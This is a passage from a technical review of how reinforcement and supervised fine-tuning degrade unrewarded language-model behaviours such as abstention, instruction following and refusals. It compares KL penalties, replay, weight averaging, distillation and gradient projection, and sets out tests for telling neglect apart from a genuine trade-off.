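The three larger models could evidently learn to abstain with little or no loss on MATH-500. Accuracy on other math tests mostly fell by a few points, with the largest drops (3 to 10 points) on a contest of only 40 problems. Some of this decline may come from faulty data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems, and about 13 percent failed. Any of these that were still solvable would have taught the model to give up on problems it could have solved. The smallest model needed more examples. When 30 percent of its training problems were unanswerable, it abstained on about 90 percent of unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on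 answerable ones stayed near its highest level.

A model that abstains on answerable problems loses reward. But the loss of abstention on unanswerable questions seems to be mostly neglect, because a model can solve the solvable problems and abstain on the rest. Still, training on a larger share of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy in most of the models. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55 to 45 percent, but it had also trained on half as many of them.

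The results on factual questions are harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues did not test the models on a comparable set of answerable factual questions. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100 percent on SelfAware. The researchers take the results as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but since training rewarded abstention only on math problems, some of the 99 percent may reflect indiscriminate abstention.

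### Instructions, reasoning length and training method

A user might ask the math model to solve a problem in under 500 words, without commas, or with a particular closing phrase. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MathIF, a test of 420 math problems, each with one to three such constraints that a program can check. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on only 50.7 percent of the problems.

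To find out what training contributes, they trained four base models on about 40,000 math problems, using reinforcement learning alone, SFT on QwQ-32B's reasoning about those problems, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The next table shows the share of MathIF problems on which each model satisfied every constraint.

| Base model | Before training | Reinforcement only | SFT only | SFT, then reinforcement |
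|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

With 420 problems, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Only Qwen2.5-7B shows a clear drop, and it lost more under SFT than under reinforcement. Adding reinforcement after SFT barely changed instruction following, although it raised that model's math accuracy from 23.1 to 32.8 percent. None of the base models followed instructions well to begin with, so these runs may understate how much a model that does would lose.

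Longer reasoning also seems to reduce compliance with instructions by itself. Fu and colleagues made a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints its responses satisfied, even though its weights had not changed. They suggest that a long text between the instruction and the answer weakens the instruction's influence.

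They then continued reinforcement on the same model with different limits on response length. The original model satisfied all constraints on 72 of the 420 problems and averaged 36.1 percent on separate math tests. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it satisfied them on 71 and averaged 40.0 percent. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it satisfied them on 60 and averaged 39.8 percent. If the difference between 71 and 60 is not chance, the longer responses reduced obedience without improving accuracy over the shorter limit. Fu and colleagues nevertheless see an inherent trade-off between reasoning and obedience in these results.

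Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, so the model could follow many instructions that it normally violated. Its accuracy on the same problems fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. In Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, accuracy fell from 51.9 to 30.0 percent, while the share of individual constraints it satisfied rose by less than a point. Because compliance barely improved, much of this drop in accuracy probably came from the interruption, which also included an inserted "Wait".

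Ordinary math training does not reward following a user's constraints, because the problems contain none. The reward may still indirectly discourage following them when it favors longer reasoning. Some constraints would conflict with correctness even without training. For instance, a strict word limit leaves less room to work out a hard problem.

Math training can even improve compliance with more ordinary requests. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR on math and tested them on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. Qwen3-8B-Base's share of successful attempts rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. Both models showed the same pattern on a second benchmark. Where the models had sometimes succeeded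 on a prompt, they came to succeed either every time or never. The fall in prompts with any success resembles the decline in Pass@256 during math training, and it would hamper later training in instruction following, since a prompt with no successful attempts provides nothing to reinforce. Each result comes from a single training run.

Wei and colleagues also reversed the experiment, rewarding only instruction following and measuring math. The models became less likely to find correct solutions to competition problems, even with repeated sampling. They had begun to state an answer immediately instead of working through the steps. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the opening token that became most likely on these problems had an average probability of only 1.9 percent before training. Changing the opening changed how often the model found a correct solution, so much of the loss came from how the model began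 its answers, and the underlying skill partly remained.

When a model was trained on math and then on instruction following, its math performance dropped sharply. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.12 largely prevented the drop but gave the smallest improvement in instruction following, and no weaker penalty preserved both math performance and the gains in instruction following. The apparent trade-off may only reflect how the penalty works, since it limits learning of the new behavior as well as loss of the old one.

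*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model after pretraining, reports a better outcome from the same order of training. After reinforcement on reasoning and code, a stage that rewarded instruction following raised the model's score on IFEval by 4.0 points to 94.5 and on the harder IFBench by 14.0 points to 77.8. Its score rose by 3.2 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and fell by 1.2 on AIME 2025, a change well within chance for a test of 30 problems. This model became better at following instructions without a clear loss of reasoning, and its final responses became shorter.

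## Methods that hold unrewarded behavior in place

To preserve the math model's refusal of dangerous requests or its knowledge of history, a developer has to add something to training that counteracts drift. The usual additions are a KL penalty, replay of other data, averaging the weights from before and after training, and distillation, in which a teacher model that still has the behavior scores the new model's responses.

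### The KL penalty

With the training prompts written out, the penalized objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

The developer needs only a copy of the starting model to compute each sampled response's original probability. Both terms average over the same prompts $D$, so the penalty protects the math model's answers about history only indirectly.

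The two-weight model of interference shows a possible drawback of this indirect protection. In the model, success starts at 0.50 on the trained prompt and 0.88 on the untrained one. With a KL penalty on the trained prompt, the first weight settles at $1/\beta$ and the second stays at 2.

| Penalty strength ($\beta$) | Weights | Success on the trained prompt | Success on the untrained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
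| 1/3 | (3, 2) | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 1/2 | (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 2 | (0.5, 2) | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The penalty preserves the untrained skill only by limiting how much the trained one improves. The weights (3, 3.5) would keep both skills, but training doesn't move the weights toward those values because the second weight affects neither the reward nor the penalty.

Some developers have dropped the penalty to speed up learning. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, says the developers omitted it from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement." *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that other reasoning recipes reduced or removed the penalty to encourage exploration, and warns that this may make forgetting worse.

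As described earlier, removing the penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, but it lowered a visual score in Lai and colleagues' runs when the model reasoned first. *GLM-5* warns that training for different goals in sequence can gradually degrade abilities from earlier stages, and its developers added a final stage to recover them. The missing penalty may have contributed to this degradation, but keeping it would probably have slowed each stage.

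A weak penalty can also help prevent the model from collapsing during training, a use separate from preserving old skills. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B on human preferences. With PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its highest reward, typically by suddenly refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences.

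### Replay of general data

Replay adds training data that exercises the old behavior. OpenAI's use of pretraining text for InstructGPT was an early example. In the two-weight model, computing the KL penalty on the untrained prompt as well would make the second weight move. With $\beta$ at 1/3, training would reach (3, 3.5), and the model would keep both skills.

Phan and colleagues tested open vision-language models that other developers had trained to reason, and report weaker perception and faithfulness. On six benchmarks of non-reasoning skills, such as recognizing text in images, the reasoning versions of two Qwen2.5-VL models mostly scored below the originals. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers rewarded several kinds of ability, scored close to its starting model.

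They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 500 steps on math and chart problems with images, using GRPO without a KL penalty. In the replay runs, they also sampled object-localization and text-recognition data. For localization, the model drew a box around a described object and was rewarded for overlap with the correct box. The text-recognition examples were used for ordinary supervised training.

Mixing such different data raises the question of how much weight each objective should have. Their method, RECAP, recomputes the weights during training. For each objective $k$, it takes the average loss over the last 10 steps, $\mu_k$, the average over the 10 steps before that, $\tilde\mu_k$, and the spread of the loss over all 20, $\sigma_k$. From these it computes

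$$c_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad i_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

The ratio $c_k$ is above 1 while the loss is falling and close to 1 once it has leveled off, and $i_k$ is larger when the loss fluctuates. The weights $\lambda_k$ average 1 over the $K$ objectives, and the temperature $T$, which is 5 in these runs, controls how much the weights differ. Training minimizes the weighted average of the losses. For instance, priority shifted from the reward for using the right answer format, which leveled off within about 50 steps, to the reward for correct answers, which kept fluctuating.

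The weights differ only slightly. Late in training, $i_k$ was about 0.3 for answer accuracy and near 0 for format, which at this temperature gives accuracy only about 6 percent more weight. The rule can also give slightly less weight to a skill that is being lost. If the loss on a replayed skill jumps from 1 to 1.25 between the two windows, its score $c_k + i_k$ is about 0.88, compared with 1 for an objective that hasn't changed. Replay still trains the skill, but the adaptive weighting doesn't protect it.

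The next table gives accuracy on six of the nine benchmarks. LISA tests whether a model can find a described object in an image, OCRBench v2 tests text recognition, and VizWiz contains questions from blind people about their photographs. The other three test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reasoning data only | Uniform replay | Uniform replay with KL penalty | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
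| LISA | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| VizWiz | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 53.1 | 62.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25.6 | 33.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| MathVision | 9.5 | 24.9 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| MathVerse | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 34.0 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning alone pushed only LISA and OCRBench v2 below their starting scores, and OCRBench v2 fell by less than a point. Replay reversed the loss on LISA in every version that Phan and colleagues tried. It did not reliably protect text recognition, even though the replayed data included text recognition.

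Uniform replay lowered scores by 2 to 5 points on the three reasoning benchmarks in the table, probably because it left fewer training steps for reasoning problems. RECAP avoided this drop. Phan and colleagues report that it also improved reasoning, but compared with training on reasoning alone, the gain was 1.2 points on a fourth reasoning benchmark, MathVista, and less than 0.3 on the other three. RECAP's advantage over uniform replay is surprisingly large given how similar their weights are. The weights can differ more early in training, when some objectives improve much faster than others, but ruling out chance would require repeated runs.

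In the same comparison, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to uniform replay lowered scores on eight of the nine benchmarks, by as much as 3.7 points on MathVision. The LISA score barely changed, so the penalty held back learning while adding little to the protection that replay already gave.

Replay with RECAP also shortened the model's reasoning. The model wrote about 67 words of reasoning per problem when trained only on reasoning data and about 27 with RECAP, with no loss of accuracy. Phan and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency, and for many users it would be, but a developer who reads the reasoning to check how the model reached its answer would have less evidence to work with.

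### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also undo part of the change after training has finished. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before preference training and $\theta$ for the weights after it, model averaging uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This requires both sets of weights but no further training and no data on the old skills.

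Lin and colleagues tested it when the main concern was the alignment tax of preference training. In their main experiments, they had OpenLLaMA-3B generate 32 responses to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the response with the highest reward, and repeated the cycle with the updated model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

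Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on the size of the weight change, low-rank updates (which restrict how the weights can change) and distillation from the starting model. All of these methods reduced the loss of old skills but also reduced the reward. The researchers varied the strength of each method and plotted reward against benchmark scores. At a given reward, averaging kept more of the old skills than nearly all the other methods. In a separate comparison using PPO, it also did much better than KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05 to 0.2.

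Replaying pretraining text came closer to matching averaging. It did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as preference data. The replayed text was then about 1.6 billion tokens, a little over 0.1 percent of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining, so it may have contained very few examples of some abilities.

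The two-weight model can't explain why averaging works so well. Its second weight is 2 both before and after training, so every average lies on the same line as the results of early stopping or a KL penalty. At the halfway point, the success rates are 0.82 and 0.78. Lin and colleagues suggest that in a real network the old and new models partly rely on different features for similar tasks, and that a combination fails less often than either alone. Their proof covers only a simplified classifier with one layer of features, but it led them to expect that averaging would help most in the early layers, where different tasks have more in common. When they averaged only the first third of the network, reward and benchmark scores rose together.

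This led to a version that gives each part of the network its own ratio. With the layers divided into $K$ parts, part $k$ of the merged model is

$$\theta^{[k]}_{merged} = \alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k = \alpha$$

Lin and colleagues look for the ratios that maximize reward at a given average $\alpha$. In practice, they take about 2,000 high-reward responses from the trained model and choose the ratios that make those responses most probable, so this step needs no data on the old skills either. Three parts, each with its own ratio, worked better than a single ratio. Six or nine parts did slightly worse than three, probably because the additional ratios fitted the reward too closely.

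The recommended average $\alpha$ is 0.2, which puts the weights four-fifths of the way from the new model back to the old one. With this setting, the layer-wise version raised the score of Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained on preferences, from 37.5 to 38.9 on reading comprehension and from 36.6 to 37.2 on translation. Its win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 8.1 to 9.3 percent. That increase is small enough that it could be chance, but there is no sign that recovering the other skills made the model less helpful.

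### Distillation from earlier checkpoints

The developers of GLM-5 trained it first on examples, then by reinforcement on reasoning, on tasks that require tools and on general conversation. In the final stage, they brought back saved checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. The current model writes a response to a prompt from a teacher's own training set, and that teacher evaluates it token by token. *GLM-5* gives the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ as

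$$\hat A_{i,t} = \mathrm{sg}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{infer}_{teacher}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi^{train}_{\theta}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the token that the current model wrote, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens it wrote before that. The numerator is the teacher's probability for $y_{i,t}$, and the denominator is the current model's. The advantage is positive when the teacher's probability is higher. For example, if the teacher's probability is 0.6 and the current model's is 0.2, the advantage is ln 3, or about +1.10. If they are 0.05 and 0.5, it is about −2.30.

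The symbol "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means the algorithm treats the advantage as a fixed number during the update, just as it treats a reward. The labels "infer" and "train" refer to the two programs that compute the probabilities, one built for generating text and the other for training.

Averaged over the tokens the model might write next, this advantage equals −KL(model ‖ teacher). The final stage is therefore much like a KL penalty without a reward, except that it compares the model with a different checkpoint for each kind of prompt. An ordinary KL penalty uses only the current task's prompts and compares the model with a single starting point.

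Distillation also compares each response with the teacher instead of with other responses, so GLM-5's developers reduced the group from 32 responses to one. Each token has its own advantage, so if the math model wrote a correct but confusing solution, distilling from a teacher that writes more clearly could discourage only the confusing passages.

Restoring a behavior with a teacher model requires storage, computation and suitable prompts. To restore refusals in the math model, its developer would need the starting checkpoint and a set of dangerous requests. The teacher could restore the behavior only to the extent that it had the behavior itself.

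### Joint and sequential teaching

If a developer has a separate expert model for each skill, a single student model can learn from all of them at once. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open-MOPD* with SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples, then used reinforcement learning to train three copies as experts in math, code and instruction following. A student that started from the same fine-tuned model wrote responses to prompts from all three subjects, and the matching expert scored each response.

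Distillation raised the student's score from 25.7 to 28.1, closing 36 percent of the gap to the experts, who averaged 32.4, each in its own subject. Instruction following fell furthest behind. It made up 20.3 percent of the prompts but only 0.99 percent of the tokens in the updates, because its responses were so short. Refusals are usually short too, so a distillation stage intended to protect them could have the same problem.

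Gao and colleagues gave more weight to subjects with short responses, shifted training toward subjects where the student was still far from its teacher, and recalculated the student's probabilities before each update. Together, these changes raised the share of the improvement to 83 percent. By their measure, disagreement between the teachers was not the main obstacle. The better of two methods for merging the experts' weights, which require no distillation, achieved 72 percent.

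Experts are not always available at the same time. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, on experts in logic, math, code, safety and instruction following, either all together or one at a time in that order. One sequential version ended with a recovery stage like GLM-5's. Another replayed prompts from earlier subjects during each stage, using the student from the end of the previous stage as the teacher for those prompts. The next table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks. The student's average before this training was 35.7.

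| Training | Models kept from earlier stages | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | none | 104 | 42.9 |
| Sequential, then recovery | one from every stage | 139 | 48.6 |
| Sequential, with replay | the previous student | 174 | 49.0 |
| Joint, one pass | all experts available at once | 104 | 48.7 |
| Joint, two passes | all experts available at once | 208 | 49.0 |

Sequential training without protection was clearly worse, but the other four results are too close to rank. They differ by less than the 0.46 points that Qiu treats as evaluation noise, and repeating the training can change the average by up to 0.75. So the order of training seems to matter much less if the student continues to train on the old subjects. Replay with the previous student allows this without storing every checkpoint, but it takes more steps and can preserve only the abilities that the previous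 student still has.

The average score on the safety benchmarks was 39.3 after sequential training, about the same as before any training, because the final stage undid what the safety expert taught. Recovery raised it to 53.6 and replay to 53.3. Both methods lowered the score for instruction following, the newest subject, by about a point. These runs measure forgetting between stages of distillation, so they don't show how well the same methods would work against a reward that keeps pushing the model in another direction.

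Training with one teacher can also more directly undo what the student learned from another. During Qiu's sequential training, the stage with the safety expert cut the student's average score on logic, math and code from 49.1 to 39.5. The next stage, on instruction following, raised it to 45.5 without teaching any of those subjects, so much of the drop probably came from how the student presented its answers rather than from a lost ability to solve the problems. Qiu also cites a planning experiment in which a student that learned from three teachers in turn forgot severely unless the teachers planned in similar ways.

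Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, found that even a single teacher's signal can be misleading. They worked with models specialized in role-playing or medicine, and used the original general model as one teacher and a frozen copy of the specialist as the other. Suppose the general teacher gives four good continuations a probability of 0.25 each, while the student gives one of them 0.4. If the student writes that one, its advantage is ln(0.25/0.4), or −0.47, so training discourages it even though it is good. A poor continuation gets a positive advantage if the teacher gives it 0.02 and the student 0.01.

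Their remedy is to compare the token with the teacher's own uncertainty. They compute how strongly the teacher endorses it as

$$s = \exp\left(\min\left(\log p_T + H,\; 0\right)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. The algorithm keeps an update that encourages the token with probability $s$ and one that discourages it with probability $1-s$. In the example with four equal continuations, $s$ is 1, so the algorithm always discards the discouraging update. This makes sense if the goal is to write good responses. If the goal is to restore the original mix of styles, the discarded update was correct, because the student was using that continuation more often than the teacher would.

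In on-policy training, a behavior the student has nearly stopped showing rarely appears in its samples. Liu and colleagues also address this known limit by sampling additional responses at a higher temperature, which makes unusual tokens more likely, and keeping those in which the teacher's encouragement is at least as strong as in an ordinary response. Compared with standard distillation from the same teachers, the two changes together raised the average over 13 general benchmarks by 4.5 percent for the role-playing model and 7.9 percent for the medical one, without weakening their specialized skills.

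### Behavior that nobody listed

These methods all add information that the task reward lacks. The KL penalty and weight averaging get it from the starting model, replay gets it from data that exercises chosen skills, and distillation gets it from teachers and the prompts on which they judge the student. More reward from the same check can't replace this information, for reasons Moya and colleagues give in their impossibility result. MCPO's penalty on mastered problems can't replace it either, because it protects only problems in the training set.

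Replay and distillation are more precise, but the developer has to decide what to include. If the math model's developer replays history questions and dangerous requests but no unanswerable questions, the model could still stop admitting ignorance. The developer might not notice, because the tests used to check the run would probably cover the same behaviors as the replayed data.

A good average score doesn't rule out this kind of loss. Qiu also merged the five experts' weights one at a time with TIES, a method that drops small and conflicting changes. The merged model averaged 50.4 on the 14 benchmarks, higher than any of the trained students. But on a set of harmful requests, an automatic judge rated only 19.6 percent of its responses as safe. The problem was visible because Qiu's benchmarks happened to include harmful requests.

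Staying near the starting model is the only protection for behavior that nobody thought to list. The KL penalty and weight averaging provide some of this protection, but they also limit changes that the developer wants. The developer still has to choose $\beta$ or $\alpha$, and increasing it until scores on the known tests begin to fall doesn't show how untested behavior has changed.

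## Tests that separate neglect from a trade-off

A developer deciding how strongly to protect a behavior needs to know how much the protection will reduce reward. Reversing the degradation reduces reward if a trade-off caused it but not if neglect did, though the developer still has to find a way to reach a policy that keeps the behavior. Training should go differently under the two explanations. In the table below, an anchor is anything added to training that holds a behavior near its original form, such as a KL penalty on prompts that exercise it.

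| Test | If the loss is a trade-off | If the loss is neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a policy with equal reward and the behavior intact | None is within reach | At least one is within reach |
| Add an anchor or a small reward for the behavior | Task reward falls as the behavior returns | Task reward holds steady |
| Vary the incentive and the amount of training | The loss follows the reward gained | The loss follows the distance traveled, even at equal reward |
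| Repeat the run with new samples | Runs with equal reward lose the same things | Runs may lose different things |
| Keep training after reward levels off | The loss stops | The loss may continue |
| Restore the behavior afterwards | Reward falls | The behavior can return quickly and reward holds steady |

The first row restates the definitions. An anchor or a later restoration can prove neglect, because success produces a policy with equal reward and the behavior intact. The other tests give weaker evidence. Interference that always pushes in the same direction would cause the same neglect in every run. Stronger incentives usually increase both reward and distance, and a reward curve that looks flat may still be rising slowly.

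A weak anchor can hide a trade-off. Suppose that the share of the math model's solutions that readers can follow has fallen from 80 to 40 percent, and that restoring all 40 points would lower accuracy by 4 points. Near the maximum of a smooth reward, the drop in accuracy grows roughly with the square of the change, so restoring the first 4 points would lower accuracy by only about 0.04 points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. The anchor therefore has to be strong enough to restore most of the behavior before the measured change in accuracy is good evidence about the trade-off.

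### Verdicts on the reported cases

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Clothing recognition in the small digit network | Neglect, for the part of the loss that oracle SFT avoided |
| Refusals lost during arithmetic training | Probably neglect |
| Abilities recovered by distillation | Mostly neglect in Qiu's runs, undecided for GLM-5 |
| Old skills on the weight-averaging frontier | Partly neglect, otherwise undecided |
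| Language consistency in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model | Neglect in math, undecided in coding |
| Admitting ignorance | Trade-off on answerable problems, mostly neglect on unanswerable ones |

The digit network is the clearest case because Shenfeld and colleagues produced a better policy with oracle SFT. The forgetting that remained under oracle SFT could be either neglect or a trade-off.

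The two refusal branches learned arithmetic equally well but lost very different amounts of refusal. The missing test is whether the web branch could do as well starting from its own weights. One way to test this would be to train it to imitate the safety branch's final responses to arithmetic problems and harmful requests. If it then matched the safety branch on both, that would show its extra loss of refusal was avoidable.

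Lu and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, then gave both identical SFT and DPO. On one set of unsafe prompts, refusal fell by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 points when it came first. Both copies had the same network size and total data, so those factors alone can't determine how much refusal a model loses. In another experiment, a lower DPO learning rate reduced the drop in refusal for both copies but preserved the gap between them. This is consistent with refusal falling more the further a model moves from its starting point, but also with a trade-off if the slower runs learned less from DPO.

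Recovering a lost skill by distillation can separate neglect from a trade-off only if the rewarded skill is measured before and after. In Qiu's runs, safety rose far more during recovery than instruction following fell, so at most a small part of the safety loss was a trade-off. GLM-5's final stage is harder to judge because it also had teachers for the rewarded skills, and gains from those teachers could hide losses caused by recovering the other skills.

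Nearly every method that Lin and colleagues tried for keeping old skills reduced reward, and weight averaging reduced it the least. The best combinations of reward and old skills that known methods achieve form a frontier, but a better policy may exist beyond it. In the two-weight model of interference, for example, the weights (3, 3.5) lie beyond the frontier that these methods trace. Averaging only the early layers of OpenLLaMA-3B improved both reward and old skills, so at least part of that model's loss of old skills was due to neglect.

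DeepSeek's language-consistency reward noticeably lowered performance only in coding, and even that drop may come from how GRPO scales rewards. Sullivan and Koller consider such drops consistent with their theorem that limiting drift limits reward. But they also say that the theorem doesn't establish how steeply reward falls as drift is limited, and that some models probably need very little drift to perform acceptably. If the trade-off becomes noticeable only near perfect accuracy, it can't explain why an unrewarded behavior degraded in a run that stopped well short of that.

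Admitting ignorance is the clearest case of a trade-off, but only on answerable problems, where the developer's reward function directly lowers the reward for it. On unanswerable problems, most of the models that Shi and colleagues trained learned to abstain with little or no loss of accuracy.

Comparing individual prompts before and after training can also help separate neglect from a trade-off. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) studied a model that names the category of an object in an image and draws a box around it. Training rewarded only the position of the box. After 500 steps, the share of correct boxes with the wrong category had risen from 6.54 to 7.94 percent, while 539 boxes had gone from wrong to correct and 402 from correct to wrong.

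On 229 of the 10,000 test images, the model gave a correct box with a wrong category after training but not before. The box had previously been wrong in 85 of these cases, and both the box and the category had been right in the other 144. On those 144 images, the model lost the category without gaining a box, which looks like neglect. However, 132 images showed the same mismatch only before training, so some of the change is ordinary variation in which images the model gets wrong. An error on one image could also result from a change that improved the model's answer on another.

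### Conflict between gradients

Researchers have also looked for trade-offs in the gradients. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the cosine between safety and task gradients while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths, and ranges from −1 to 1. It was negative during parts of training, and the paper concludes that safety and usefulness inherently conflict.

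As the two-weight model showed, the harm from such a conflict may be avoidable. Projection gives the cost of avoiding it in a single step. Let $g$ be the gradient that raises reward and $a$ the gradient that strengthens the behavior. When the two conflict, training can use

$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot a}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

To first order, a step along $g'$ leaves the behavior unchanged and raises reward by $1-\cos^2$ times as much as the original step. This fraction is 91 percent at a cosine of −0.3 and falls to zero only at −1.

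In the two-weight model, the cosine is about −0.45, so projection keeps 80 percent of the progress per step. Training then moves in a straight line from (0, 2) to the policy that keeps both skills, (3, 3.5), but takes 25 percent more steps. If the second weight is frozen, the cosine is −1 and projection stops all progress, as expected in a true trade-off.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested gradient projection on training data in which a quarter of the examples were harmful. During ordinary training, the cosine between the task and safety gradients stayed negative throughout. With projection, the model reportedly learned its task and remained safe, so the loss was avoidable despite the persistent conflict. The harmful examples trained directly against safety, so it was not strictly an unrewarded behavior in this experiment.

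Protecting more behaviors can reduce progress on the training objective. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) protects general abilities during safety training, rather than the reverse. It takes gradients from several small reference datasets and periodically recalculates the subspace they span. Removing the part of $g$ in that subspace reduces first-order progress by the share of $g$'s squared length that lies there. Adding another dataset can increase that share but can't reduce it.

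The most direct measurements for reinforcement fine-tuning come from *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, separately on math, science, logic and code. The total weight changes from the four GRPO runs were almost perpendicular to each other, with cosines around 0.00001, while those from SFT had cosines of 0.1 or more. Two random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so the GRPO changes were about as unrelated as random directions.

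Yet training on math raised the science score from 34.9 to 42.5 percent. An update can therefore change performance on a task considerably even if it is perpendicular to the update that training on that task would produce. Such an update could also lower performance.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the small overlap to the advantages in a GRPO group summing to zero, which cancels whatever the responses' gradients have in common and leaves only their differences. If $V_i$ and $V_j$ measure the typical size of these differences for two tasks, the expected inner product between the tasks' gradients is at most $V_iV_j$. This bound applies only when both tasks are trained by reinforcement. In the math model's run, refusals have no advantages, so the math update has to be compared with the full gradient of a refusal, which is not reduced by this cancellation.

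A measurement at the start of training can also miss damage that develops later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theory in which fine-tuning may gradually curve into directions on which safety depends. Under the paper's conditions, movement in those directions grows with the square of training time and the resulting loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time would multiply the loss by 16. The paper calls this degradation structurally inevitable, but its proof covers only fine-tuning under those conditions, and training with an anchor could follow a different path.

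### Runs at several model sizes

If losses came from a shortage of capacity, a larger network should lose less for the same gain. The evidence is mixed. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models after instruction tuning and DPO and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. The clearest exception was citing sources, which deteriorated more in small models. Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting after instruction tuning tended to decrease with size. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off under SFT was the same from 3 to 14 billion parameters. None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement fine-tuning.

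Zhu and colleagues did test reinforcement at two sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate model for each of four subjects and added the weight changes to one network. The combined network kept about 94 percent of the separate models' performance at the smaller size and 95 percent at the larger one, compared with 65 to 67 percent for SFT. A single model trained by reinforcement on the subjects in turn did about as well as the separate models at both sizes. The four reasoning skills evidently fit in one small network, but the experiment did not test refusals or other dispositions.

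If forgetting declines as networks get larger, the cause could be either more capacity or less interference, because a larger network also has more directions in which updates can avoid each other. Forgetting that stays the same as the network grows is more informative, because it is evidence against a shortage of capacity.

### The case for a single mechanism

One could argue that neglect is a trade-off whose downside is hard to see. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so if terse solutions become more common, other responses must become less common. On this view, solutions became less clear because probability shifted from clear solutions to terse ones.

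However, the probability that correct responses gain can come from wrong ones. In the earlier example, terse and clear solutions could both have become more common as the math model reached 90 percent success. Even after the wrong responses are gone, moving probability from clear to terse solutions does not increase reward if both are correct. The argument holds for admitting ignorance on an answerable problem, because raising the probability of abstaining leaves less for guesses that might be correct. It also holds for clarity if clear solutions are slightly less accurate. But it cannot explain the loss of historical knowledge during math training, because answers about history and solutions to equations belong to different distributions.

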